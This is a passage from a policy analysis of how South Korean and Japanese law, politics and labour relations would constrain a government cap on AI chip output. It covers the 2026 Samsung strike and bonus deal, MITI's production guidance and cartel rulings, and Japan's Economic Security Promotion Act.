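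The Elliott and Mason cases show that such pressure can make the state liable even though the fund is legally separate from it. But after Foxton's ruling, a foreign investor will find it hard to claim damages under this treaty because of the fund's vote alone. Both tribunals also had unusually good evidence of wrongdoing, because Korean criminal courts had already established who gave which order. Wingtech has no comparable convictions to rely on in its claim against the Netherlands.

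Asking Samsung's managers directly would not be much safer, because shareholders could sue the board, as they could at ASML. The grounds would be South Korea's Commercial Act, which since July 2025 has required directors to be loyal to shareholders as well as to the company.

A cap passed openly by the National Assembly would be much easier to defend. It would apply to SK hynix as well as Samsung, and passing it would not require deceiving a pension fund. American investors could still claim expropriation, but under an annex to the trade agreement, nondiscriminatory regulation that protects public welfare counts as expropriation only in rare circumstances.

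The agreement also has an exception for measures that a government considers necessary for its essential security. If South Korea invoked it against an American investor, a footnote would require the tribunal to find that the exception applies. That would probably end the case, though shareholders from other countries might sue under treaties with weaker exceptions.

### Why the state wants more chips

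Finding a majority for such a law would be harder. On 29 January 2026 the National Assembly passed the Semiconductor Special Act, which commits the state to helping chipmakers expand. It creates a special account to fund the industry until 2036 and a committee under the president, and requires a new national plan every five years. The government must also provide power lines, water and roads for designated chip clusters, and can skip the usual feasibility studies (Jinwook Jung, "Special Act on Strengthening and Supporting the Semiconductor Industry", *The Asia Business Daily*).

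President Lee Jae Myung, a liberal unrelated to the Samsung family, wants to go further. His government and the chip companies plan an 800 trillion won (roughly $600 billion) cluster in the south-western region of Honam. In July his policy chief, Kim Yong-beom, wrote that production capacity was "the new national power". He described the new factories more as a national project than as company investments, according to Financial News' *Kim Yong-beom* (2026).

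Kim also made an argument that would count heavily against a cap. When memory is scarce, he wrote, customers care more about who can deliver than about who has the best product: "Today's supply shortage breeds tomorrow's competitors." He meant Chinese memory makers, which can sustain losses for longer because the state supports them. If China stayed outside an agreement, a Korean cap would produce the shortage he fears. A cap that also limited Chinese factories would largely resolve his concern, provided Koreans trusted the inspectors.

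#### The parties and the 52-hour week

The two main parties agree on most of chip policy. In December 2024 the conservative People Power Party and the camp around the liberal Democratic Party each introduced a chip bill. The Center for Free Enterprise, a free-market think tank in Seoul, compared the bills and found that both provided for a presidential committee, a special account, five-year plans and faster permits for chip clusters. They differed mainly on working hours.

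South Korean law limits the working week to 52 hours, including overtime. The conservative bill would have let chip researchers and their employers agree in writing to exceed this limit, but the Democratic Party refused to accept that provision. In March 2025, the conservative government of the time proposed a partial workaround. Companies could already get permission for weeks of up to 64 hours for three months at a time, and the government wanted to extend that period to six months.

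The Democratic Party won the presidency that June, and the act of January 2026 left the exemption out after labour groups objected. A Korea JoongAng Daily editorial, *Mega-special zone law needs a 52-hour workweek exemption*, called for flexibility for construction workers as well as researchers. It pointed out that TSMC's contractors in Kumamoto had built around the clock.

By the summer of 2026 the government was having second thoughts. In October the ruling Democratic Party introduced a bill for the new regional zones. Its most disputed proposal would let research staff in the top 3 per cent of earners negotiate their own hours. The Korean Confederation of Trade Unions, which has more than a million members, immediately condemned the plan. The party's floor leader, Han Byung-do, then promised a second version without the labour exemptions and said parliament would take its time (*Ruling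 party introduces chip cluster bill as union opposes labor exemptions*, The Korea Times, 2026).

Ko Dong-jin of the People Power Party has proposed exempting chip researchers nationwide from working-hours rules. He thinks a Honam-only exemption would give companies there an unfair advantage, according to Herald Business' *PPP lawmaker introduces nationwide semiconductor R&D working-hours exemption bill, rejecting Honam-only approach*.

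The parties are arguing about how hard engineers should work to keep South Korea ahead in chips, and neither has asked whether the country should make fewer. A freeze at today's output would remove much of the reason for the cluster in Honam, where the Democratic Party has its most loyal voters. The unions' success in January is some evidence that chipmakers do not get everything they want from parliament. But the unions were defending their members' working conditions, and they would have little reason to support a cap that eliminated jobs.

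### Does Samsung steer the government?

Some Koreans call their country the "Republic of Samsung", and the merger is good evidence for that view. Park's staff had predicted in writing that critics would accuse the government of helping a conglomerate with its succession at shareholders' expense, and the government still went ahead. Presidents have pardoned members of the Lee family three times. Lee Kun-hee was pardoned in 1997 for bribing a former president and in 2009 for tax evasion, and his son was pardoned in 2022. The company also has allies in parliament, such as Ko Dong-jin, a former co-chief executive of Samsung Electronics.

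But Korean governments have also hurt Samsung badly when they wanted to. In 1967, after a smuggling scandal, Samsung's founder handed a newly built fertiliser company to the state. In 1980 the military government took away the group's television station. The merger did not spare the family from inheritance tax. After Lee Kun-hee died in 2020, his heirs faced a bill of more than 12 trillion won.

The government has forced a chaebol to give up making memory chips. After the 1997 financial crisis, President Kim Dae-jung wanted the big groups to stop duplicating one another's businesses. LG did not want to sell its chip company, LG Semicon, but LG's creditors stopped lending to it, and in 1999 it sold the company to Hyundai's chipmaker. The merged business is now SK hynix.

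When Kim Dae-jung's government pressed LG Semicon to give up its factories to a new owner, it probably came closer than any other democratic Korean government to the kind of pressure a cap on output would need. The pressure worked because LG Semicon was deep in debt and the government had great influence over the banks. Samsung and SK hynix now earn so much that no bank could threaten them. Kim was also trying to make the industry stronger, and he didn't limit what the factories produced.

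The state looks stronger than Samsung when it acts through courts and statutes, but much weaker when it relies on private understandings. Judges imprisoned Lee twice, and the president who helped him in private went to prison too. The family's history suggests how a government could win its support for a cap. The Lees own so little of Samsung Electronics that keeping control may matter more to them than a few years of lower profits, so the government could offer to protect that control in return. It would have to make the offer publicly, as part of the law, or prosecutors might treat it as another bribe.

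Civil servants have their own reason to insist on a statute before ordering Samsung to cut output. Moon Hyung-pyo went to prison for using his ministry to carry out a president's wishes about Samsung, so an official who received a similar request today would be wise to ask for written instructions.

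## The threatened Samsung strike of May 2026

In May 2026 Samsung's chip workers came within hours of an 18-day strike over bonuses. The government threatened to ban the strike, and the labour minister took over the pay talks himself the day before it was due to start. The dispute is good evidence of how South Korean ministers react when they expect Samsung to make fewer chips, and of what its workers want from the AI boom.

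### How SK hynix's bonuses led to a strike call

The union that later led the dispute grew from about 6,300 members in September 2025 to more than 76,000 by April 2026, over half of Samsung Electronics' roughly 130,000 employees in South Korea. JURIST's *Samsung Electronics reaches last-minute wage deal with labor union* (2026) attributes this growth to SK hynix's move to put 10 per cent of its yearly operating profit into bonuses. Samsung's workers saw SK hynix's workers receive record payouts for making similar chips.

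Samsung paid bonuses out of profit too, but managers set the amount each year, and no bonus could exceed half of an employee's annual salary. That limit became harder to defend as profits rose. In the first quarter of 2026, the chip division made an operating profit of 53.7 trillion won (about $36 billion), or 94 per cent of the company's total, according to Asia Business Daily (2026). The union demanded 15 per cent of the division's operating profit and an end to the limit.

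The National Labor Relations Commission, a state body that mediates disputes, began talks between the two sides on 11 May. The union left the talks in the early hours of 13 May and kept to its plan to strike from 21 May to 7 June. It expected more than 45,000 people to take part.

### The minister's power to stop a strike

Emergency labour adjustment lets the labour minister ban a strike for 30 days. Under Article 76 of the Trade Union and Labour Relations Adjustment Act, the minister can use it if a dispute threatens serious harm to the national economy or to people's daily lives, and either involves a public service or is large or unusual in nature. The minister must first consult the commission's chair, but does not need approval from the commission, a court or parliament.

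When the minister announces the order, strikers must return to work immediately and the commission starts to mediate. Within 15 days, its chair decides whether to send the dispute to compulsory arbitration. The arbitrators' award then binds both sides like a collective agreement. Either side can challenge the award in court, but only on the grounds that it is unlawful or exceeds the commission's authority, and the award stays in force during the challenge. Anyone who strikes during the ban faces up to two years in prison or a fine of up to 20 million won (about $14,000). Although the ban is short, an award may settle the dispute before it ends.

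Labour ministers have used the power only four times since it was created in 1963. According to Asia Business Daily's *Government Hints at Invoking 'Last Resort' Emergency Mediation Authority*, the Korea Shipbuilding and Engineering strike of 1969 and the Hyundai strike of 1993 both ended in a settlement soon after the order. The other two orders were against pilots at Asiana Airlines and Korean Air in 2005, and both disputes went to compulsory arbitration.

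Whether Samsung met the legal test was debatable. Its sales in 2025 equalled about 13 per cent of South Korea's economic output, and it earned more than nine-tenths of its revenue abroad, but a company's size does not prove serious harm. The lawyer Song Youngseop, writing about a Hyundai strike in 2016, argued that the test requires a public interest comparable to that of a utility. Asiana's passengers had felt the effects at once, because the airline cancelled nearly a third of its flights. Asia Business Daily's *Government Weighs 'Emergency Mediation'* noted that Samsung, by contrast, had goods worth 52.6 trillion won in stock at the end of 2025 and could have supplied customers from it for a while.

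The ministers disagreed in public. On 14 May the industry minister, Kim Jung-kwan, called Samsung's chip business virtually the country's only core strategic asset and said that an emergency order would be unavoidable if the strike began. The decision was up to the labour minister, Kim Young-hoon, a former train driver who had once led the Korean Confederation of Trade Unions. He posted the same day that, in his experience, negotiating was harder than striking, and urged both sides to keep talking.

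Three days later Prime Minister Kim Min-seok said that the government would consider every lawful measure, including an emergency order. The two main union federations accused the government of using economic arguments to destroy the right to strike. The International Labour Organization, the UN's labour agency, has repeatedly recommended that South Korea abolish the power to issue such orders. An order would have been legally risky, and also embarrassing for a president who had promised "respect for labour".

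### What the government thought a strike would cost

The industry minister and the prime minister both estimated that a strike would cost 1 trillion won (about $665 million) a day and up to 100 trillion won in total. The daily figure is believable for a complete stoppage, because the chip division was earning almost 600 billion won a day in operating profit alone. But at that rate an 18-day strike would cost only 18 trillion won. The other 82 trillion depended on the assumption that the strike would ruin every wafer in the factories. The industry minister said a wafer takes more than five months to process. Financial News' *Samsung Electronics Faces Strike Crisis* (2026) gives other estimates of 18 to 40 trillion won for the whole strike.

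The union replied that earlier slowdowns at Samsung had been planned and were linked to maintenance, equipment checks and production adjustments. Tolomia (2026) reported in *South Korea's president is urging Samsung to reach a labor deal* that the union accused officials of ignoring its evidence and relying entirely on the company's version.

The union had good reason to doubt the higher figure of 100 trillion won, because it reflected what might happen if the protection of equipment, materials and products failed completely. The labour act requires this protective work to continue during any strike. On 18 May a court partly granted Samsung's request for an injunction and ordered the unions to follow that rule, with penalties of 100 million won a day for each of the two main unions. Samsung calculated that it would need 7,087 people at work every day to comply.

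### How a chip factory slows down

On 20 May, the day before the planned strike, Samsung began what the industry calls a "warm-down" on some production lines. According to Financial News' *Some Production Lines Begin 'Warm-Down' Ahead of Strike* (2026), it fed in fewer new wafers and adjusted the pace of each step so that wafers already on the line could move to a point where they could safely wait.

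A sudden stop can damage wafers because each one goes through hundreds of steps and cannot safely sit between some of them. Photoresist changes if it sits too long before being exposed and developed. A freshly cleaned or etched surface reacts with air and moisture, so the next layer may not stick properly. If a machine fails in the middle of a step, the wafers inside may have received only part of a layer. Machines also drift out of calibration when idle, and engineers must test them again before trusting the results. Ahn Ki-hyun of the Korea Semiconductor Industry Association said recovery would take at least seven days after even a minimal stoppage, and more than a month after a larger one.

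A cap on output would cause few of these losses if the government gave enough notice. Samsung would start fewer wafers each week and finish those already begun, so shipments would fall gradually over the following months. Memory makers already know how to cut production, as Samsung did in 2023 when a glut had pushed prices down. An order that took effect overnight would be much more wasteful, so a cap should either limit the number of wafers a company may start or limit finished chips from a date several months ahead.

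The government's warnings in May would still make a cap harder to defend. At 1 trillion won a day, cutting chip output by a fifth for a year would cost about 73 trillion won if prices stayed the same. Ministers could reply that prices would probably rise and that a limit on high-bandwidth memory alone would affect only part of production. But they would have to explain why a loss that justified talk of banning a strike was now acceptable every year. They also could not use emergency labour adjustment to impose the cut, because it can only stop strikes and lockouts, which reduce production.

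### The deal and the dispute among the unions

The labour minister joined the talks on 20 May, after another attempt at mediation failed, and the two sides reached a deal hours before the strike was due to begin. The deal gave chip workers less than the union had asked for, but far more than Samsung had offered a few days earlier.

| | Union's demand | Samsung's earlier offer | Deal |
|---|---|---|---|
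| Bonus pool | 15% of the chip division's operating profit | 9–10% of operating profit, if profit exceeded 200 trillion won | 10.5% of the chip division's operating profit, on top of the existing bonus |
| Limit for each worker | None | Half of annual salary | None on the new bonus, half of annual salary for the existing one |
| Duration | Guaranteed in the contract | More discretion for managers | Ten years |

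The deal also raised pay by an average of 6.2 per cent, according to Jin's *Samsung's unionised workers in South Korea approve pay deal* (2026). Samsung will share 40 per cent of the new pool across the whole chip division and give the rest to individual business units according to their results. It will pay the bonus in its own shares, after tax. Workers may sell a third of the shares at once, another third after a year and the rest after two years. The first payment is due in spring 2027 if shareholders approve it in March, according to The Tribune's *Samsung’s semiconductor division employees to receive special bonus in spring 2027* (2026).

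Members approved the deal on 27 May by 46,141 votes to 16,474, on a turnout of 95.5 per cent (Financial News' *Path opened for bonuses of up to 600 million won* (2026)). The opposition came largely from workers making phones, televisions and home appliances, who got very little from the deal. Donghaeng, a union with many members in those businesses, had left the joint bargaining group before the vote. It asked a court in Suwon to suspend the agreement, but the court refused in June (권, *법원, 삼성전자 DX노조 '임금협약 효력정지' 가처분 기각* (2026)).

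By early June about 18,000 members had left the main union over the difference in bonuses, and it no longer represented a majority of Samsung's workers, according to Tech Times' *Samsung First-Ever Majority Union Collapses* (2026). In September Donghaeng planned rallies near the Lee family's home and bought an advertisement in Times Square in New York. It wanted 1,000 Samsung shares for each worker in the consumer business, but the company refused to reopen the talks (The Straits Times' *Samsung appliance workers escalate bonus fight with protests* (2026)).

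Another union, the National Samsung Electronics Union, had taken part in the negotiations and the vote. In early December it also rejected the bonus clause and planned to challenge it in court. All its delegates from the chip division resigned in protest. The main union insists that the deal is valid and wants to negotiate alone for 2027, according to the Korean technology site iNews24.

SK hynix had an easier year than Samsung. Its production workers first rejected a 60-40 split of their bonuses, then accepted half in cash and half in shares. Nam (2026) reported in *SK hynix unions agree to receive half of bonuses in cash* that 57 per cent of voters supported the final version.

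### What workers would gain or lose from a cap

Samsung's new bonus, like TSMC's, depends on profit and not on the number of wafers produced. Chip workers could therefore gain from an output cap if it raised memory prices enough to increase profit and they kept their jobs.

Workers would lose a lot of money if profits fell. The main union expects the division to make about 370 trillion won in 2026, which would put nearly 39 trillion won into the pool. It estimates that a memory worker with a salary of a little over 80 million won would receive about 750 million won in total bonuses, roughly 710 million of it from the new scheme. A 20 per cent fall in profit would reduce the 710 million by around 140 million won, more than a year and a half's salary. Because Samsung pays in shares that workers cannot sell all at once, they would also lose money if a cap lowered the share price.

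State compensation paid to Samsung might not help its workers, because none of it would enter the bonus pool if the company's accountants did not count it as operating profit. A government that wanted the unions' support would need to write the workers' share into the law.

A cap could also deepen the split among Samsung's employees. The consumer business lost 800 billion won in the second quarter of 2026, partly because memory and other components had become more expensive. If a cap raised memory prices, the increase would protect the chip workers' bonuses at the expense of the people who make phones. If prices did not rise, the chip workers would bear more of the loss. The two groups would find it hard to campaign together against a cap, but a deal that satisfied both would also be hard to reach.

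### Could unions strike against a cut?

South Korean courts have generally refused to protect strikes against government policy, because an employer cannot grant what the strikers want. A strike to make parliament repeal a cap would therefore probably be unlawful. A strike over how Samsung carried out the cap might be lawful, especially under parliament's amendments to the labour act, which took effect in March 2026.

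South Koreans call the amendments the "Yellow Envelope" law, after a campaign in which people sent small donations in yellow envelopes to workers whose employers had sued them for damages over strikes. The law limits such claims. It also widens the definition of a labour dispute, which used to cover only the setting of working conditions. The definition now includes "managerial and business decisions affecting working conditions", in the law firm Hwawoo's translation. Layoffs and transfers caused by restructuring can now be grounds for bargaining and, if talks fail, for a strike.

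In September 2026 the labour ministry issued guidelines that interpret this narrowly. A union can demand bargaining only once a company has decided on layoffs or is clearly preparing them, not when it has merely announced a plan that might one day cost jobs. The ministry applied this to Samsung's planned factories in the south-west, whose effect on working conditions it considered too uncertain to require bargaining, according to The Korea Times' *Labor ministry's new guidelines exclude profit-linked bonus demands from mandatory bargaining* (2026).

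Under these guidelines, a freeze at current output would give unions almost no lawful reason to strike. The same would probably be true if Samsung moved some lines from high-bandwidth memory to ordinary memory and kept the same staff. But if a deep cut came with confirmed layoffs, the union could demand talks about who lost their jobs and on what terms. If mediation failed and a majority of members voted in favour, it could strike.

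Workers would find it harder to strike over lost bonuses. The guidelines also exclude demands for a fixed percentage of profit from compulsory bargaining, so a union could not lawfully strike to raise its share from 10.5 per cent to make up for a cap. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Firms need not bargain over profit-linked bonuses, Labor Ministry says* explained that a union could still demand higher basic pay or a bonus of a fixed amount. In practice, workers angry about a cap could lawfully strike over their salaries.

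The courts may not accept the ministry's reading. The Federation of Korean Trade Unions promised to sue employers who rely on the guidelines to refuse to bargain, and argued that the government cannot narrow a law that parliament has passed. Kwon Hyuk, a professor of labour law at Korea University, expects that the ministry will have to issue new guidelines whenever a similar dispute arises. As with ASML's works council, the union would have a much better argument if officials had merely asked for the cut than if a statute had required it.

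The government might want to end such a strike with emergency labour adjustment, but its own cap would weaken the argument that lost production threatened the economy. It could still argue that the strike could ruin wafers or cause a shortage of the ordinary memory that the cap did not cover.

Strikers would also have less power over Samsung under a yearly cap, because the company could use its idle machines to catch up after a strike. If the cap held a factory a fifth below its capacity, Samsung could make up the output lost in an 18-day strike in about ten weeks, as long as enough people had stayed at work to protect the wafers.

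## Japan's production cuts by ministry request, 1965 to 1984

For decades, when a glut pushed prices down, Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) persuaded companies to cut production mostly by asking them. It asked cotton mills, steelmakers and oil refiners, and in the 1980s it asked chipmakers. If requests were enough, a government could limit AI chip production without passing the kind of law that Taiwan and South Korea would need. But one steelmaker defied MITI in 1965, and prosecutors later put oil companies on trial for production and price agreements they had made with the ministry's knowledge.

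### How administrative guidance worked

Japanese officials call such a request administrative guidance, and a company can ignore it without breaking the law. But MITI had strong power over manufacturers in its early years. Armstrong and Urata (2026) write in *Economic Security and the Revival of Industrial Policy in Japan* that the government set up the ministry in 1949 to ration foreign currency. A factory that needed foreign raw materials could not buy them unless the ministry allocated it the currency.

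In 1952, when the price of cotton yarn was falling, MITI recommended that the big spinning mills together make no more than 150,000 bales a month. It suggested a maximum for each mill and announced that it would cut the raw cotton imports of any mill that did not comply. All the mills complied, and the price soon steadied, according to Yoshikawa (1983), in *Fair Trade Commission vs. MITI*.

Yoshikawa, a Tokyo lawyer, thought fear was only part of the explanation. Companies in a glut usually wanted to produce less if their competitors did too. A private agreement to cut output would normally have been an illegal cartel under the Antimonopoly Act of 1947, which the Fair Trade Commission enforces, but a request from MITI seemed to offer a way around the law.

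### The Sumitomo Metal affair

Demand for steel fell in early 1965. In July the presidents of the six largest steelmakers agreed to hold production for the next three months to 90 per cent of its rate between October 1964 and March 1965. They asked MITI to endorse the limits, hoping that this would protect them from prosecution and bind all six companies, according to *Capitalist Politicians, Socialist Bureaucrats?* (Miwa and Ramseyer 2002), which reconstructs the episode from newspapers of the time.

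Sumitomo Metal, one of the six, went along reluctantly. It had invested heavily in new equipment and exported more than its competitors. It accepted limits on steel for the Japanese market but wanted exports left out of the quotas.

A quota based on past output is especially costly for a growing company. Suppose two steelmakers each made 10 million tonnes at full capacity in the reference year, and the second has since built a plant that raises its capacity to 15 million. A 90 per cent quota allows each of them 9 million tonnes. The first leaves a tenth of its capacity idle, while the second leaves two-fifths idle and still has to repay the loans for its new plant. The second also loses customers it could have won from the first.

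In November Sumitomo announced it would stop cooperating. MITI's vice-minister, Sahashi Shigeru, responded on 19 November that the ministry would restrict the company's imports of coking coal, which steelmakers use in their blast furnaces. Sumitomo said it had a right to manage its own business and threatened to sue.

MITI's threat to restrict Sumitomo's coal was weaker than it sounded. The company had two months' coal in reserve and wanted to produce about 10 per cent more than its quota. If MITI had allowed it only enough coal for the quota, the reserve would have covered the difference for around 20 months. To exhaust the reserve within six months, MITI would have had to cut the company's coal supply by a third. Sumitomo could also have imported pig iron, which needed no allocation. In the end MITI let it have all the coal it needed for its quota.

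The two sides settled in January 1966. Sumitomo had exceeded its quota for October to December by 88,000 tons, of which it had exported 55,000. The industry disregarded the exports and deducted the other 33,000 tons from the company's next quota. In August, with demand recovering, Sumitomo's president said that the company would not comply if the limits continued into October. MITI ended them that month.

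Most Western scholars have treated the affair as proof of MITI's power. The legal scholar Frank Upham wrote that Sumitomo's president had to visit the heads of the other steelmakers in December and promise to cooperate. Miwa and Ramseyer, who quote Upham's account to dispute it, argue that Sumitomo won because it got its exports excluded. They have the better case on what the company gained, though they oppose the whole idea that Japanese officials directed the economy. But Sumitomo accepted a deduction and stayed in the scheme for another seven months, so the result was a compromise that favoured the company.

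A similar exemption for exports would make a cap on AI hardware almost useless. Steelmakers could exempt exports because they mainly wanted to raise prices in Japan. But Japanese makers of chip equipment sell most of their machines abroad, and a machine adds to the world's supply of AI chips wherever the buyer installs it.

### Quotas in the oil industry

MITI had more legal authority over oil. Under the Petroleum Industry Act of 1962, it published a yearly supply plan, and each refiner had to submit a production plan. The ministry could recommend changes to a refiner's plan but could not enforce them. It preferred to let the Petroleum Federation, the industry's trade association, divide the total among its members.

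For the six months from October 1962, the refiners' draft plans totalled 25 per cent more crude oil than MITI's plan allowed, partly because companies had inflated their figures. Under MITI's guidance, the federation then gave each company a share based equally on its past sales, past crude oil use and capacity, as the Tokyo High Court described in its 1980 judgment.

Idemitsu, a fast-growing refiner, objected for much the same reason as Sumitomo. It had opened a 100,000-barrel-a-day refinery in 1963, and its quota left much of this capacity idle. In November it resigned from the federation. It gave way the following January, after MITI indicated that it would issue a formal recommendation, but it got a larger quota in return. Miwa and Ramseyer maintain that MITI never threatened to punish Idemitsu. But the High Court found that the ministry treated Idemitsu unfavourably when it licensed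 new equipment in 1966, partly as a sanction for the dispute. The ministry could therefore penalise a company years after it refused a request, through a seemingly unrelated decision.

#### The judgment on production limits

In 1974, after the first oil crisis had driven up prices, the Fair Trade Commission asked prosecutors to charge the oil industry, the first time it had sought criminal penalties for a cartel. One case concerned the federation and two of its leaders, who had set quotas for the year from October 1972. The quotas applied to refiners that processed about 97 per cent of the country's crude oil outside Okinawa.

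According to Yoshikawa, the Tokyo High Court held on 26 September 1980 that a ministry may give guidance to each company separately but may not invite companies to act together. The quotas were therefore illegal, even though MITI had encouraged them. The court still acquitted all the defendants, because they had good reason to believe they were acting lawfully. MITI officials had told parliament in 1962 that they would rely on voluntary talks within the industry. The ministry dropped the quotas in 1966, but they later returned, and it was again giving the industry guidance on them in 1972. Companies in a similar scheme today could hardly claim the same belief, because the judgment established that such quotas are illegal.

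#### The judgment on prices

The other case concerned 12 oil companies that had agreed on five price rises in 1973. Since 1971, MITI had limited how much of the rising cost of crude oil they could pass on to customers, and had told them to consult it before raising prices. The High Court convicted the companies and their executives, and gave the executives suspended prison sentences of four to ten months. On 24 February 1984, the Supreme Court upheld most of the convictions but acquitted two companies and one executive for reasons unrelated to the ministry's guidance.

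The Supreme Court allowed companies to agree on the highest price rise they would ask MITI to approve, as long as each then decided for itself whether to raise its prices and by how much. The companies in this case had also agreed to raise their prices to the approved maximum on the same date. MITI had wanted to hold prices down, so the court did not accept that the companies were cooperating with MITI's guidance.

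| What the companies did | Ruling |
|---|---|
| Each limited its own output at the ministry's request | Lawful (Tokyo High Court, 1980) |
| Their trade association divided up production with the ministry's encouragement | Illegal, but the defendants reasonably believed it was lawful (Tokyo High Court, 1980) |
| They agreed to raise prices together to the approved maximum | A crime (Supreme Court, 1984) |
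| They made an agreement in order to cooperate with lawful guidance | Excused (Supreme Court, 1984) |

The Supreme Court expressly accepted that an agreement made to cooperate with lawful guidance could be excused, so Miwa and Ramseyer go too far when they conclude from these cases that following MITI's informal instructions was a crime. To be lawful, the guidance must meet a real need by reasonable means and must not conflict in substance with the aims of the Antimonopoly Act, which include protecting consumers. MITI's limits on oil prices fitted those aims fairly well. A request to make fewer AI chips would raise prices, so the government would have to persuade judges that public safety outweighed the cost to buyers.

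Two foreign-owned oil companies stayed away from the price meetings because they feared the Fair Trade Commission, although the other companies later told them what the group had decided. Chipmakers with many foreign shareholders would probably be at least as careful.

### Recession cartels

Companies could restrict output together without this risk if the Fair Trade Commission approved a recession cartel, an exception that parliament added to the Antimonopoly Act in 1953. The Commission could approve one only if the product was selling below its average production cost and much of the industry was at risk of going out of business. The companies also had to show that they could not solve the problem by becoming more efficient.

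Permission made the cartel legal but did not compel anyone to join, which is one reason the steelmakers turned to MITI in 1965. MITI also disliked recession cartels, because it worried the commission would interpret the conditions strictly. It promoted separate laws that let the minister responsible for an industry approve cartels, often after only consulting or notifying the commission. By Yoshikawa's count, companies formed 19,762 cartels under these laws between 1953 and March 1982, and only 265 under the Antimonopoly Act's own exceptions.

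Parliament abolished recession cartels in 1999. They would not have suited a cap on AI chips anyway, because an industry with record profits could not have claimed to be selling below cost.

### The 1993 rule that guidance is voluntary

Japanese courts also limited what officials could do to people who refused guidance. In the Tokyo suburb of Musashino, the mayor denied water to a developer who would not contribute to local schools. A court convicted the mayor in 1984, and the Supreme Court upheld the conviction in 1989. In 1985 the Supreme Court held that a city owes damages for the delay if it withholds a permit because a developer rejects its guidance.

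Parliament made this approach a general rule in 1993. The *Administrative Procedure Act* (1993), in Japanese Law Translation's English version, defines guidance as a request that a person or company act, or refrain from acting, to achieve an aim within the agency's responsibilities. Under Article 32, guidance depends on voluntary cooperation, and officials may not treat anyone unfavourably for refusing. Article 34 forbids them to imply that they might use a licensing power to force compliance when they cannot or do not intend to use it. If a company asks for the guidance in writing, Article 35 generally requires officials to provide it.

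MITI's threat to restrict Sumitomo's coal supply would clearly break these rules. Officials today also could not lawfully delay a chip equipment maker's export licence to punish it for refusing to cut output. A company might still comply because it hoped for a subsidy. No company has a right to a new subsidy, and a company that refused the request and then got no subsidy would struggle to prove that officials were punishing it.

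### When producers gain from making less

Whether companies would voluntarily agree to cut output depends largely on the price elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly buyers react to a change in price. An elasticity of -0.5 means buyers purchase 0.5 per cent less when the price rises by 1 per cent. The percentage change in output divided by the elasticity gives an estimate of the percentage change in price. A 10 per cent cut in output raises the price by about 20 per cent if the elasticity is -0.5, but by only about 5 per cent if it is -2.

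Worked example: all producers cut output by 10 per cent. The cost figures are invented.

| | Before the cut | Elasticity of -0.5 | Elasticity of -2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 90 | 90 |
| Price (index) | 100 | 120 | 105 |
| Revenue | 100 | 108 | 94.5 |
| Costs that fall with output | 40 | 36 | 36 |
| Fixed costs | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Profit | 30 | 42 | 28.5 |

Revenue rises by 8 per cent in the first case and falls by 5.5 per cent in the second. Profit does better than revenue because the companies also spend less on materials and energy. But if one company in the first case kept its output the same while the others cut theirs, it would sell 100 units at the higher price and raise its revenue to 120. Even companies that gain from a cap therefore have a reason to exceed it.

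Buyers of AI chips would probably pay much more in the short run, since demand already exceeds supply. Over several years they could cancel data centres or get more work out of the chips they already have, which could turn producers' early gain into a loss.

The three makers of high-bandwidth memory are the most likely to accept a moderate cap. Each would lose sales to the other two if it cut output alone, but all three might earn more if they cut together. They would still argue over which year to base their quotas on. SK hynix led this market in 2025, so using that year would preserve its lead over Samsung, which has been trying to catch up.

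TSMC and ASML have less to gain from an output cap because they face so little competition. If making less and charging more were most profitable, they could already have done it. A cap could help them only if they have been keeping prices down to protect long-term relations with customers. Rapidus, the new Japanese foundry, would have the strongest reason to resist, because it has hardly any past output on which to base a quota. Tokyo Electron would also lose if governments capped chips but not machines, since chipmakers would need less new equipment and have no reason to pay more for it.

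### Why companies would want an order instead of a request

Even companies that expected to profit from a cap would take a legal risk by agreeing on one among themselves, because Japan's Antimonopoly Act still prohibits competitors from jointly limiting production, according to the law firm Ohebashi. The 1980 judgment allows a minister to ask each company separately to make less, but none would want to go first without knowing that the others would follow, and if they discussed it with each other, they might be forming a cartel.

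Foreign competition authorities could also act, because many of the customers who would pay higher prices are American or European. American courts may excuse a company that a foreign government has compelled to restrict sales, but a request is usually not enough. When Japan limited car exports to the United States in 1981, the two governments presented the limits as compulsory so that American customers could not sue the carmakers for running a cartel.

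A statute that set a binding limit for each chipmaker would largely solve both problems. The companies would not need to agree with one another, and they could show a foreign court that they had no choice.

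## Japan's present laws and its veto share in Rapidus

No current Japanese law sets a binding limit on each chipmaker's output or clearly lets a minister set one. The laws on shortages and supply security let ministers pay companies, question them and ask them to make more. Ministers have firmer control over exports. The state also has influence because it has financed much of the country's new chip capacity.

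### The Economic Security Promotion Act

The Economic Security Promotion Act of 2022 is Japan's main law on supply chains. Under it, the cabinet can designate a product that people or businesses widely depend on if Japan relies, or is likely to rely, too heavily on foreign supplies. Yomiuri Shimbun's *Japanese Govt to Reduce Risks for Companies Investing in Overseas Projects Vital* (2026) confirmed that chips are designated.

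A company that wants state support can then submit a plan for securing supply. Submitting one is voluntary under the English text, Japanese Law Translation's *Act on the Promotion of Ensuring National Security Through Integrated Implementation* (2022). Once the minister approves a plan, the company must report on it every year. The minister can withdraw approval if the company does not follow the plan, and can instruct it to change a plan that no longer fits the ministry's policy for that product. A minister might try to rewrite the chip policy and then tell companies to revise their plans downwards, but the act requires the policy to serve stable supply.

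Article 5 requires the government to consider the economic impact of any control measure and to go no further than is reasonably necessary for national security. A cap meant to prevent an AI catastrophe might pass that test. But Article 5 only limits powers the government has under other articles, and none of those powers allows it to cap output.

When parliament amended the act in June 2026, the economic security minister, Kimi Onoda, told members that people and companies should in principle be free to do business, with regulation kept to the minimum necessary. Committees in both houses asked the government to respect companies' autonomy, according to the Cabinet Secretariat's summary of the debates, *経済安全保障推進法等改正法案の審議について* (2026).

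The amendment mostly concerns financial support. The government will take on the risk of losses to attract private investors to strategic projects abroad, according to Jiji Press' *Japan to Support Economic Security Biz Projects Abroad* (2026). The amendment also gives suppliers, customers and investors a duty to try to cooperate on stable supply. If a supplier plans to close, sell or move a plant and this endangers an approved plan, the minister can ask those involved for information and talks, as the Cabinet Office explained in *経済安全保障推進法等の改正概要* (2026). The government asked parliament only for a right to make requests, even for companies that might stop making something vital. These provisions take effect by mid-December 2026.

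The lower house added a clause that could matter more in the long run. It requires the government to promptly review what else it needs to do to stop economic activity from endangering national security. The committees wanted the review to cover naphtha shortages and cyberattacks by advanced AI, and they named Anthropic's model Claude Mythos. They had in mind better defences for essential services, not fewer chips, but a government that came to favour a cap on chip output could use the review to propose one.

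### The emergency law of 1973

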